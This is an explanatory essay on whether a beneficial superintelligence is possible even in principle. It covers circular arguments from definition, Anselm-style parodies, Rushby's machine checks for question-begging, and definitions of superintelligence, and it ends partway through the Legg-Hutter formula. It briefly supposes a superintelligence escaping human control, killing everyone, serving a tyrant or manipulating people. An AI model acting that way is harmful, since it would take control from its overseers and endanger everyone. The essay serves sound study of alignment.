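# Can a superintelligence be beneficial? Arguments from definition and arguments from substance

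## What is claimed when someone says a superintelligence could be beneficial

*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, defines a superintelligence roughly as a hypothetical mind, usually pictured as a computer program, that is much more intelligent than any human. Rob Bensinger and colleagues set a higher bar in *The Problem* (2025), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they reserve the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Most writers use the abbreviation ASI, for artificial superintelligence.

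Arguments about artificial superintelligence (ASI) are mostly about how soon it might come and how likely it is to end badly. A prior question is whether a beneficial one could exist at all. Some people hold that nobody could ever build a superintelligence that leaves the world better off, however long they worked at it. Others have tried to prove the opposite. In 2024, for example, a user of the online forum LessWrong tried to do so with an argument about a giant table of answers.

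The two camps dispute the possibility claim, which holds that a system could be both superintelligent and beneficial. "Beneficial" means that the system makes the world better, by some stated standard, than it would be without the system. If doctors eradicate malaria while a superintelligent system contributes nothing, the system has not been beneficial, because the world would have improved just as much without it.

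The possibility claim is weak, and people often mistake it for one of these stronger claims:

- Whatever superintelligence somebody actually builds will probably be beneficial.
- We know how to build a beneficial one.
- Every superintelligence would be beneficial.

The last of these, that every superintelligence would be beneficial, differs from the possibility claim, which says only that something could be both superintelligent and beneficial. A convincing story in which a superintelligence kills everyone refutes the first claim but not the possibility claim. To refute the possibility claim, someone has to show that no possible superintelligence would be beneficial. The first claim also doesn't imply the possibility claim. If superintelligence were impossible, "every superintelligence would be beneficial" would be true only because there could be no superintelligences, just as "all four-sided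 triangles are blue" is true because there are no four-sided triangles.

### A few terms

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to bring something about. It need not have feelings or desires. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Stockfish takes a queen to help it win, and winning is its final goal.

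A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For each action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability given that action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the largest sum. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so this agent prefers it to a guaranteed outcome worth 4.

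A system is aligned if it pursues the goals that its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue. This is different from being beneficial. An ASI that serves the tyrant who built it is aligned with its maker but may be a disaster for everyone else, and a misaligned ASI might do some good by luck.

Authors also set very different standards for alignment, so two who both say that an aligned superintelligence is possible may well mean different things. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a low standard in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will kill everyone. He would accept a system that carries out one enormously powerful engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Few would call that beneficial without a good deal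 of argument about what would have happened otherwise.

Yudkowsky's standard still requires a superintelligence to do useful work. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the book's website, describes alignment as the challenge of getting useful work out of an ASI, reliably and without a catastrophe. Sealing a superintelligence in a cave with no connection to anything would therefore not meet the standard, since *Superintelligence FAQ* calls the result "possibly safe but definitely useless".

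### Four grades of possibility

The word "could" needs as much care as "beneficial". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, complains that researchers typically assert solvability in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, and don't explain "in principle". The phrase might mean at least four things. Each example below satisfies the meaning it illustrates but, as far as anyone knows, not the next one listed. The last example satisfies them all.

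- **Consistent:** the description contains no contradiction. A wheel that turns forever and drives a mill without fuel is consistent. Nothing in the description conflicts with anything else in it, though thermodynamics forbids the wheel.
- **Physically possible:** the laws of physics allow it. A contagious virus that reverses ageing seems to belong here. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), where an aerospace engineer turns the job down because science has no good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like.
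- **Buildable:** people could make it with foreseeable technology. The 128-digit binary key that opens a stranger's encrypted file is buildable in the plainest sense, since anyone could type it.
- **Findable:** people who cannot check every candidate could still arrive at it. Engineers find a sound design for a bridge without trying every arrangement of steel, because a theory of loads tells them which designs to trust before any traffic crosses.

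Whatever is findable in this sense is also buildable, whatever is buildable is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is consistent. None of these steps works in reverse, as the examples show. The fuel-free mill, for instance, is consistent but physically impossible. A proof therefore needs a new premise to move from a weaker grade to the next stronger one, and that premise is usually the hard part. The three premises are that physics permits the thing, that somebody will have the tools and the theory to build it, and that somebody can pick the right candidate out from the wrong ones.

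People most easily overlook the step from buildable to findable. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need around 10^22 years to try them all. The right key exists and is short enough for a child to enter, but someone who doesn't have it has no practical way to find it by trying keys.

A beneficial superintelligence would be harder to recognise than the right key. Whoever tries the right key knows at once, because the file opens, but there is no equivalent test for a candidate ASI. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to finding out whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The borrower can work out that this is a poor moment to steal. Humanity might not survive a test with the full sum if the answer is no. Another post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved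 problem*, describes a related difficulty, which is that people would have to oversee systems smarter than they are. So even if one of the designs engineers could build were perfectly good, people might have no grounds for choosing it over the others.

For impossibility, the implication runs the other way. If the idea of a beneficial superintelligence contained a contradiction, such a system would be impossible at all four grades. Showing that today's methods cannot produce one would leave open whether later methods could and whether physics allows it. Anyone who says "impossible in principle" and supports it with the failings of current AI systems has argued for a weaker conclusion than the one they stated.

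In a footnote to the same 2026 essay, Yudkowsky writes that mathematics cannot prove AI safe, even in principle. A machine could still be beneficial without such a proof, just as a bridge can stand for a century without a proof that it will. If he is right, this limit on guarantees affects how people might find a beneficial system, but it is not evidence that none can exist.

### Why consistency gives a model and not a machine

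Someone might hope to draw a stronger conclusion from consistency than this. By the model existence theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard formal language for "all", "some", "and" and "not") has a model. So if the idea of a beneficial superintelligence contains no contradiction, there is a model with a beneficial superintelligence in it.

Proving that the sentence "there is a beneficial superintelligence" is logically consistent shows much less than it seems to. Every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model, which is a set of objects together with a decision about which predicates apply to which objects, such that all the sentences come out true. The sentence here can be written "there is an x with S(x) and B(x)", where S stands for "is superintelligent" and B for "is beneficial". It is true in a model that contains only the number 7, with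 S and B both applying to 7. The existence of such a model doesn't show that a real superintelligence could benefit anyone.

The obvious repair is to add sentences that tie the letters to their meanings, for instance that S(x) holds only if x outperforms every human at each task on some long list. This makes the result more informative, but it also makes consistency harder to establish, and the theorem doesn't help with that because it assumes consistency. If someone also added the correct laws of physics and showed that the whole collection was still consistent, they would have a mathematical description of some universe that obeys those laws and contains a beneficial superintelligence. That would show that such a system is physically possible, but not that our universe, with its particular history and engineers, contains one or ever will.

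In logic, a model can be very different from what its axioms were meant to describe. Suppose, as nearly everyone does, that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that they then cannot prove their own consistency, so one can add the sentence "there is a proof from these axioms that 0 = 1" without producing a contradiction. By the model existence theorem, the enlarged set has a model, and in that model some object satisfies the formal description of a proof that 0 = 1. The object is a kind of infinite number that no one could write out as a list of steps, so it is not a proof in the sense anyone intended.

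### Definitions that settle the question

The number 7 counted as a superintelligence because nothing had fixed the word's meaning. A definition can also give the word the wrong meaning.

Suppose a hospital director calls someone "a perfect doctor" only if that person cures every patient. By definition, then, perfect doctors cure every patient, and we can see this without knowing any medicine. But the definition doesn't help us decide whether a perfect doctor could exist, because that depends on whether anyone could cure every patient, which is what people wanted to know in the first place. Now suppose a colleague defines a perfect doctor as one who knows the whole medical literature and diagnoses more accurately than any panel of specialists. An examiner could check for both without knowing how any treatment turned out. Whether such a doctor would cure everyone is then a question about diseases,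 and the answer is probably no, since some diseases have no cure yet.

The director has a definitional conception of a perfect doctor and the colleague has a substantive one. A definitional conception of superintelligence requires good results or good goals for the word to apply. A substantive conception describes abilities that can be stated and checked without saying whether the results are good. MIRI's wording is substantive, since a machine could surpass people in science, commerce and war and be good or bad for them.

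If "superintelligence" means whatever computer program brings about the best outcome, then a superintelligence can be beneficial as long as some program can bring that outcome about. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that machines far cleverer than people could be beneficial, because the program that brings about the best outcome might not be very intelligent. A definition can also rule out a beneficial superintelligence. This happens if someone counts nothing as a superintelligence until it has escaped all human control, and counts that escape as harm.

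### Who needs the answer

The claim that a beneficial superintelligence is impossible in principle needs the most direct answer, because if it is true, research on aligning superintelligence cannot succeed. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that if alignment is not solvable, the community that works on it is not viable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has challenged the field to prove that such systems can be controlled at all. The answer also matters for policy. *How hard a problem is alignment* discusses a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic, an AI company. Its five levels include "Apollo", after the Moon programme, and "impossible". Clear evidence for the Apollo level would be a reason to spend far more on safety research, and clear evidence for "impossible" would make the case for an enforced pause before anyone builds AGI or ASI.

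How long a pause on developing superintelligence should last depends on why a beneficial one is said to be impossible. If the idea contains a contradiction, the pause should be permanent, but if people do not yet know how to build one, it should last until they do. MIRI takes the latter position and wants progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI) halted until ASI "can be made alignable".

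The institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. This forecast is about systems built with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. The same leaders also expect that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects that worry them, but they call this a long-term hope that is not realistic for near-term systems.

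Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that nothing on his list is about anything being impossible in principle, and that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". He thinks the problem is lethal because people have no such book and must get things right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone if it is misaligned. In the terms used above, he thinks an aligned superintelligence is buildable but doubts that we are on course to find one in time. His view of present methods had not softened by May 2026, when he wrote in *Irretrievability* that no wise engineer would attempt an ASI "with anything remotely like modern methods and modern levels of understanding".

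Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky's book with Soares unproven, in part because nobody has settled how hard alignment is. The more hopeful half of his position is also unproven. Yudkowsky supports his metaphor of a textbook from the future with a precedent from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through sigmoids, S-shaped curves that work badly across many layers. Researchers then adopted a far simpler formula, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked much better. This precedent shows that a simple solution can be available for decades before anyone adopts it, but it doesn't show that alignment has one. Inventors also spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, which are impossible.

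## What makes an argument circular, and how to test for it

"Snow is white, therefore snow is white" is a valid argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and here the premise and the conclusion are the same sentence. It is also useless, because it gives someone who doubts that snow is white no reason to change their mind. Someone who calls a proof circular is therefore objecting that it relies on a premise a doubter had no reason to grant, even if the conclusion follows.

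Philosophers say that a circular argument begs the question, meaning that it uses a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept. Aristotle did not count "P, therefore P" as a deduction, because he required the conclusion to differ from the premises. The entry *Fallacies* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the modern view that the step is logically valid and that the fault is epistemic, which means it concerns what people have reason to believe.

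The encyclopedia's examples show two ways to commit the fault. In the first, from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, someone argues that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone may express their opinions without restriction. The premise restates the conclusion in other words. In the second, someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it involves murdering people. This premise doesn't restate the conclusion, and everyone agrees that murder is wrong. But defenders of capital punishment have no reason to accept the premise, because they think capital punishment is justified killing and so not murder. The arguer has treated an open question as settled by using the word "murder".

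Arguments about superintelligence are more likely to go wrong in the same way as the capital punishment argument. Hardly anyone would write "a beneficial superintelligence is possible, so a beneficial superintelligence is possible", but a writer could much more easily write "whatever brings about the best outcome is a superintelligence", which sounds like a harmless remark about how to use a word.

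### What a definition may do

Anyone may give a word a new meaning. The entry *Definitions* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a stipulative definition, and as an example invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are rational by definition but, as with the hospital director's perfect doctors, that doesn't tell us whether any exist.

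On the traditional account, a stipulative definition has to meet two conditions:

- **Eliminability:** for every sentence that contains the new word, there is an equivalent sentence without it.
- **Conservativeness:** anything in the old vocabulary that people can prove with the definition, they could already prove without it.

A definition should not let us prove anything about numbers that we couldn't prove without it. Suppose we call a number G if it is greater than 3 and less than 10. "Some G is even" then means "some number greater than 3 and less than 10 is even", which we could prove without the definition. Now suppose we call a number G if it is greater than y and less than 10, and we don't fix y. Setting y to 3 makes 5 a G, and setting y to 7 makes 5 not a G. That is a contradiction, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so this faulty definition lets us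 "prove" new claims about numbers, including 0 = 1.

Conservativeness limits what can be proved by defining "superintelligence". Suppose someone gives a definition that meets both conditions and uses it to prove that a superintelligence could be beneficial. We can then eliminate the word from the conclusion, and the sentence that remains was already provable from the author's other assumptions. The definition may have made the proof shorter or easier to read, but it added no information about machines.

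Names need more care than general terms because using a name assumes that exactly one thing fits its description. In classical logic, we can define "largest prime" as a prime number with no prime above it, even though no such number exists. But "let p be the largest prime" is legitimate only after a proof that exactly one number fits the definition. Similarly, "call a machine benign if it leaves everyone better off" doesn't assume that such a machine exists, but "let M be the machine that leaves everyone better off" does.

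A descriptive definition, unlike a stipulative one, is supposed to match what people already mean, so a poor match is a good objection to it. An author who redefines "superintelligence" has therefore either changed the subject or made a claim about ordinary usage that needs defending. An author who uses the new meaning in the proof and the old one in the conclusion is equivocating. The same mistake occurs in the argument that death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and so happiness is death, which uses "end" to mean both "finish" and "purpose".

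### Anselm's God, Gaunilo's island and Leibniz's wheel

The most famous attempt to prove from a definition that something exists is the ontological argument for the existence of God, which Anselm published in the eleventh century. He defines God as something so great that we can conceive of nothing greater. If this thing existed only in our minds, he argues, we could conceive of something greater, namely a thing just like it that also existed in reality. But we can conceive of nothing greater, so it must exist in reality.

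A monk named Gaunilo answered Anselm by describing a lost island, the most perfect of all islands. If that island existed only in our minds, we could conceive of a better one, just like it but also existing in reality. So the perfect island must exist too. Nobody believes this, but the argument has the same form as Anselm's. Gaunilo's readers could therefore conclude that something was wrong with Anselm's argument before they could say which step was at fault. Adams (1971) thought the island showed that Anselm's assumptions about existence need modifying, if not rejecting.

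Defenders of Anselm reply that we can always conceive of a greater island, perhaps one with another beach. This is the right sort of reply to a parody, because they point to a difference between an island and God and claim that the original argument depends on it.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684) makes a criticism that bears more directly on superintelligence. It separates nominal definitions, which list marks for recognising a thing, from real definitions, which also show that the thing is possible. Leibniz's example was the fastest possible motion. We understand the phrase, but he argued that no such motion can exist. If a wheel turned with the fastest motion and one of its spokes were lengthened beyond the rim, the tip of the spoke would move faster than the rim, so the rim's motion would not be the fastest. Leibniz assumed that speed has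 no upper limit, which physicists no longer believe, but we can still understand a definition without knowing whether the thing it defines is possible.

A definition that hides a contradiction lets people derive opposite conclusions, so Leibniz wanted to know that a definition was real before he drew conclusions from it. He had in mind the version of the ontological argument in which God has every perfection and existence is a perfection. He wrote that this argument shows at most that God exists if God is possible, so someone still has to show that God is possible.

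"A machine that is far more intelligent than any human and leaves the world better off" is a nominal definition. It helps us recognise such a machine, but it doesn't show that one is possible. This gap matters more here than in Anselm's proof of God's existence. Leibniz argued that Anselm's proof shows only that God exists if God is possible, which is still a surprising claim. With the same correction, a proof that rests on this definition shows only that a beneficial superintelligence is possible if it is possible.

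### A parody about superintelligence

In 2024 a LessWrong user called drocta wrote a parody in reply to the argument about a giant table of answers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that by some method we achieved the best possible outcome.
2. We would want nothing more than that from a superintelligence, so let's call the method, whatever it was, "a superintelligence".
3. It is therefore possible for a superintelligence to produce the best possible outcome.

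drocta admitted that the parody was somewhat unfair and left out almost all of the original argument, so it can't show by itself that the original fails. It isolates one move, and the author of the original proof had made that move openly in the same discussion. The author asserted that any computational process that achieves the best possible outcome for you is a superintelligence, and didn't think anyone would disagree.

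drocta did disagree, and gave another example. Suppose that "a superintelligence" means a computer whose clock runs faster than some speed N. Someone might argue convincingly that such a computer could lead to good outcomes. This shouldn't persuade a person who thinks that a superintelligence could not, because that person never meant a computer with a fast clock. For drocta, nothing counts as an artificial superintelligence unless it is more intelligent than any human, in some reasonable sense of "more intelligent".

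There are five ways to test an argument like this, and each works on serious arguments as well as on the parody.

### Replace the word by its definition

In the parody, "a superintelligence" means whatever achieves the best possible outcome. If we put that into the conclusion, we get "it is possible for whatever achieves the best outcome to achieve the best outcome", which no longer mentions intelligence. Anyone who grants that something could achieve the best outcome already accepts this conclusion.

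A more careful author would keep it in. Let C(x) mean that x is far more capable than any human, and let B(x) mean that x is beneficial. Define S(x), "x is a superintelligence", as "C(x) and B(x)". The author wants to establish the first line below, and the other two follow by replacing S(x) and dropping the repetition:

- Possibly, there is an x with S(x) and B(x).
- Possibly, there is an x with C(x) and B(x) and B(x).
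- Possibly, there is an x with C(x) and B(x).

The last line is the original question. The sceptic doubts that anything could be both far more capable than people and beneficial, and the definition doesn't make this easier to prove. It does make the claim that every superintelligence is beneficial true by logic alone, but only in the way that the director's perfect doctors cure every patient.

Replacing a word requires people to agree on its definition, and often they don't. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a method for this situation in *Verbal Disputes*. Roughly, he calls a dispute verbal if the parties would stop disagreeing once they agreed on what some key word means. For example, two people who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree on whether Pluto is one, but two people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Chalmers's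 test is to ban the word and have the parties look for something they still disagree about using the remaining vocabulary. If they find nothing, the dispute was verbal.

If we ban the word "superintelligence" from the 2024 discussion, people can still disagree about whether any machine far cleverer than humans could achieve the best outcome, so the dispute is not merely verbal. drocta didn't think that an aligned superintelligence was logically impossible, and objected only that the proof failed to show that one was possible. Without the word, drocta's disagreement with the proof's author was mainly about the argument and hardly at all about its conclusion.

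People who want to keep the word "superintelligence" can split it in two. They might use "superintelligence-1" for whatever achieves the best outcome and "superintelligence-2" for whatever is far cleverer than any human. Nobody would then accept "a superintelligence-1 could achieve the best outcome" as proof that a superintelligence-2 could. A book chapter titled *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* grants that this method is helpful but objects that it assumes we control what our words mean. The worry seems fair, because a reader may accept a special meaning at the start of a proof and still have the ordinary one in mind by the end.

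### Ask whether a doubter could accept each premise

A doubter might think that any machine far cleverer than people would do more harm than good. This doubter can still accept the parody's opening supposition, because careful people with good institutions and ordinary computers might achieve the best possible outcome.

The next line is harder to accept. If it only gives "superintelligence" a new meaning, the doubter can accept it, but then the conclusion is something the doubter never denied. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, the line means that whatever achieved the best outcome would have to be cleverer than any human. The doubter has no reason to believe this and, as drocta pointed out, would suspect that the best possible futures contain no superintelligence.

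A stubborn enough person can reject any premise, so a refusal is weak evidence that an argument is circular. The test is whether the doubter could have a reason to accept the premise that doesn't already depend on the conclusion. The only reason given in the parody is that we would want nothing more from a superintelligence, which doesn't show that something that satisfied our wishes would be intelligent.

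### Build a parallel argument for something absurd

Gaunilo's method works here too. Suppose doctors had a method that cured every cancer. That is all we would want from a homeopathic pill, so we call the method "a homeopathic pill". It is therefore possible for a homeopathic pill to cure every cancer. Since this argument convinces nobody, the same steps shouldn't convince anybody about superintelligence.

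drocta built a parallel argument about politics. Someone suspects that a certain ideology can never lead to good outcomes. An opponent takes the best results that any government could achieve and gives the ideology's name to whatever procedure achieves them. The critic would object that the ideology has certain properties, P and Q, and that nobody has shown that those are compatible with good government. drocta thought the objection would be right even if P and Q were fuzzy and people had not agreed on how to make them precise.

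A vague word can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a man with a full head of hair is not bald, and a precise definition cannot make him bald. Similarly, a program that controls a thermostat is not a superintelligence, even if it happens to be just what the best outcome requires. This answers one defence of the original proof, that people use "superintelligence" without a precise definition and the proof supplies one.

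### Look for a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails

A purely circular argument passes this test, because there is no case in which P is both true and false. The test is useful because it catches the error of dropping a special definition and returning to the ordinary meaning. The argument is then that every superintelligence is a computational process, and some computational process could achieve the best outcome, so some superintelligence could achieve the best outcome.

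Compare it with this argument: every penguin is a bird, and some birds can fly, so some penguins can fly. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the form is invalid. drocta identified the same flaw. If the author had shown that something was true of every computational process, it would also have been true of every superintelligence. But showing that it is true of some computational process doesn't establish that the process is a superintelligence.

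We can also describe a failing case about machines. Suppose a modest program for scheduling vaccinations and irrigation could bring about the best outcome, and every possible machine cleverer than people would ruin it. Then some computational process could achieve the best outcome, but no superintelligence could. Even if this case is unlikely or false, the premises don't establish the conclusion unless they rule it out.

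So the parody fails in one way if "superintelligence" has its special meaning and in another if it has its ordinary one. The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion about Anselm in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* summarizes him as holding that all such arguments are either invalid or question-begging. He thought many of them have two closely related readings, one invalid and the other question-begging. A reader who switches between the two without noticing may think they are a single valid argument with acceptable premises.

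### Check whether a premise is equivalent to the conclusion

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, showed how a computer can help check whether an argument begs the question. In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm's Ontological Argument* (2018), he used PVS, a program that engineers use to verify hardware and software designs. PVS checks each step of a proof written in a formal language and makes it easy to change a premise and see what still follows. Rushby extended the work in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging* (2020).

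Call the conclusion C, the premise under suspicion Q, and all the other premises P. Rushby has three definitions:

- **Strict begging:** given P, Q and C are equivalent. We can prove C from P and Q, and we can also prove Q from P and C.
- **Weak begging:** Q and C become equivalent once we add a plausible and innocuous assumption to P.
- **Indirect begging:** after routine steps, Q supplies exactly what a key step of the proof still needs.

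He found at least one of these in every version of Anselm's argument that he examined. The simplest case is a version that the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta published in 1991. Its first main premise is that there is a being than which none is greater. Its second is that if a being does not exist in reality, some being is greater than it. This version also assumes that of any two different beings, one is greater, so only one being can be the greatest.

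The premise about beings that don't exist in reality strictly begs the question. "If x does not exist in reality, then something is greater than x" is logically the same as "if nothing is greater than x, then x exists in reality", which means that if x is the greatest being, then x exists. Since only one being can be the greatest, this is equivalent to the conclusion that the greatest being exists.

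In 2015, Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter gave a different reading of Anselm, in which he speaks of *something* than which there is nothing greater, and there could be several such things. The conclusion is now that at least one of them exists in reality, while the premise still implies that all of them do. Because the premise is stronger than the conclusion, the argument is no longer circular by the strict test. If we add back the assumption that of any two different beings one is greater, there can be only one such thing, and the premise and conclusion are equivalent again. Rushby therefore counts this version as weak begging.

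Eder and Ramharter also offered a different premise, that anything which exists in reality is greater than anything which does not. It does not beg the question in either the strict or the weak sense. But when Rushby worked through the proof in PVS, he reached a point where all that remained was to show that one particular existing thing was greater than one particular thing that didn't exist. When he used PVS to generalise that gap, he got the premise itself, apart from some rearranging. He concluded that the premise looks designed to fill the gap. He found the same pattern in two more elaborate versions, one adapted from Richard Campbell's work.

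Rushby could rewrite most versions of the argument so that the proof doesn't use the meaning of "than which there is no greater". He calls such an argument vacuous, and he considers vacuity a more serious defect than begging the question. The proof still works if we replace the phrase with "most perfect island", as in Gaunilo's objection. Replying that someone could always improve an island no longer helps, because the proof doesn't depend on what "greater" means. The 1991 version can't be rewritten this way, because it needs that meaning to show that exactly one being is the greatest. Rushby thinks the defect carries over from the rewritten arguments to the originals. Someone could disagree by saying that they believe the original premise because of what it says about greatness.

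Computers have found other kinds of fault in such arguments. *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) reports that the theorem prover LEO-II found a previously unknown inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's version of the ontological argument. Any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises, so Gödel's premises imply both that God exists and that he doesn't. Two other programs fully verified a slightly different version by Dana Scott. This shows that Scott's conclusion follows from his premises, but not that the premises are true.

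We can apply the strict test to drocta's parody. Let m be the method that achieved the best outcome. Let A(m) mean that m achieves the best outcome, and S(m) that m is a superintelligence. The premises are A(m) and S(m), and the conclusion is "S(m) and A(m)". Given A(m), S(m) is equivalent to the conclusion, so S(m) strictly begs the question.

### Why equivalence isn't enough

This test is too broad. Given S(m), the conclusion is true exactly when A(m) is true, so A(m) also strictly begs the question, even though the doubter was happy to accept it. Good arguments fail the test too. Suppose Ann is as tall as Bob and Bob is as tall as Cara. It follows that Cara is as tall as Ann. Given the first premise, the second is equivalent to the conclusion, but anyone could check the second by measuring Bob against Cara without having seen Ann.

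Oppenheimer and Zalta used an example with the same structure against Rushby, who discusses it in a later addition to his paper. They also argued in *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022) that begging the question is a fault of whole arguments, not of single premises. Rushby disagrees, because philosophers who accuse Anselm of circularity normally point to a particular premise. But he accepts that his definitions catch too much, including the premise that there is something than which nothing is greater, which the argument needs to get started. He says that his tests pick out candidates and that people have to judge which of them beg the question.

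He is less willing to give way on arguments of the form "p or q; not q; therefore p". Once we accept "not q", he argues, we cannot believe "p or q" independently of p, so "p or q" begs the question. This seems wrong. Suppose a detective believes that either the butler or the gardener opened the safe, because only they had keys. She then learns that the gardener was abroad and concludes that the butler did it. Her reason for believing that it was one of the two is still the keys, so learning where the gardener was did not make her argument circular.

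Eder and Ramharter point out that the premises of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, and that an argument can persuade people only if they can accept the premises before they notice that the conclusion follows. The Christian organisation Reasonable Faith makes a similar point in *does the ontological argument beg the question*, where it defends a modern version of Anselm's argument that starts from the premise that it is possible that God exists necessarily. In the modal logic that the argument's defenders use, this premise is equivalent to the conclusion that God does exist necessarily. Reasonable Faith replies that the equivalence only shows that the argument is valid, because someone could find the premise plausible before they believed the conclusion.

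That is a good reply to the charge of equivalence, but it doesn't show that the premise has much support. Someone else might find it just as plausible that God possibly does not exist, and in the same logic this implies that God necessarily does not exist. Two people can start from similar intuitions and prove opposite conclusions, so they need a further reason to trust one intuition over the other.

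An argument's premises therefore need support that doesn't depend on its conclusion. Rushby quotes the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who says a premise begs the question when the arguer's belief in it depends on "his or her reason to believe the conclusion". A proof assistant can't detect this dependence, because it is in people's reasons and not in the formulas. If the detective had believed it was the butler or the gardener only because she was already sure it was the butler, the same argument would have begged the question.

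The same is true of S(m), the premise that m is a superintelligence. In drocta's parody, the only reason to believe it is that m achieved the best outcome. But suppose examiners had tested m beforehand and found that it surpassed every human expert in mathematics, engineering and strategy, without asking whether its results were good, and then learned that m had achieved the best outcome. They could conclude that a superintelligence can achieve the best outcome. S(m) would still be equivalent to that conclusion given A(m), but a doubter would have a reason to accept S(m), because the examiners' results didn't depend on whether m was beneficial.

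## What "superintelligence" and "beneficial" can mean

The examiners who tested m on mathematics, engineering and strategy had to decide what the exam should cover, and somebody else had to decide what makes one outcome better than another. Writers on superintelligence have made both decisions in many ways, and some of their definitions combine the two.

### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he inferred that such a machine could design still better ones, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He opens the article by claiming that human survival depends on building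 such a machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. That condition would be redundant if docility were part of the definition, so Good's conception is substantive, and someone who accepts it can still think the machine would kill us.

It is harder to tell whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition includes good goals. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy paper that questions the promises people make for the technology, treats this definition as the canonical one. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Social skills don't imply good intentions, since a swindler can have excellent ones. Wisdom might, since we usually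 hesitate to call someone wise who understands everything and devotes their life to cruelty. If "general wisdom" includes wanting what is worth wanting, the definition includes good goals. But the phrase could also mean sound judgement about complicated affairs, which a tyrant's adviser could have. This second meaning seems likelier, since Bostrom lists wisdom among the fields in which one brain can be smarter than another.

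Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and does not include wisdom in the definition. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, calls the definition "provocative but fuzzy" and objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence measurably. Benthall thinks the only domains that matter to Bostrom's argument are those that help a machine become more intelligent. Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers", all of which a machine could have no matter how bad it was: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

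*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* objects to the idea of a scale with people somewhere in the middle and superintelligence at the top. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different cognitive abilities, suited to their own surroundings, and it isn't obvious what "more intelligent overall" would mean for them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure intelligence with a single number, but less of a problem for Good or Bostrom, who require superiority in every field or nearly every field. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of a decathlon, we can say who did better without agreeing on how to weigh the javelin against the hurdles.

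### The Legg-Hutter formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did want a single number, and one that would apply to people, animals and machines alike. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into this formula, where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

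- **π** is the agent, which for this purpose is a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- **μ** is an environment, meaning a program that answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess could be one, with a reward for winning. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total.
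- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments have a small K.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that μ gets in the sum. Each extra bit halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

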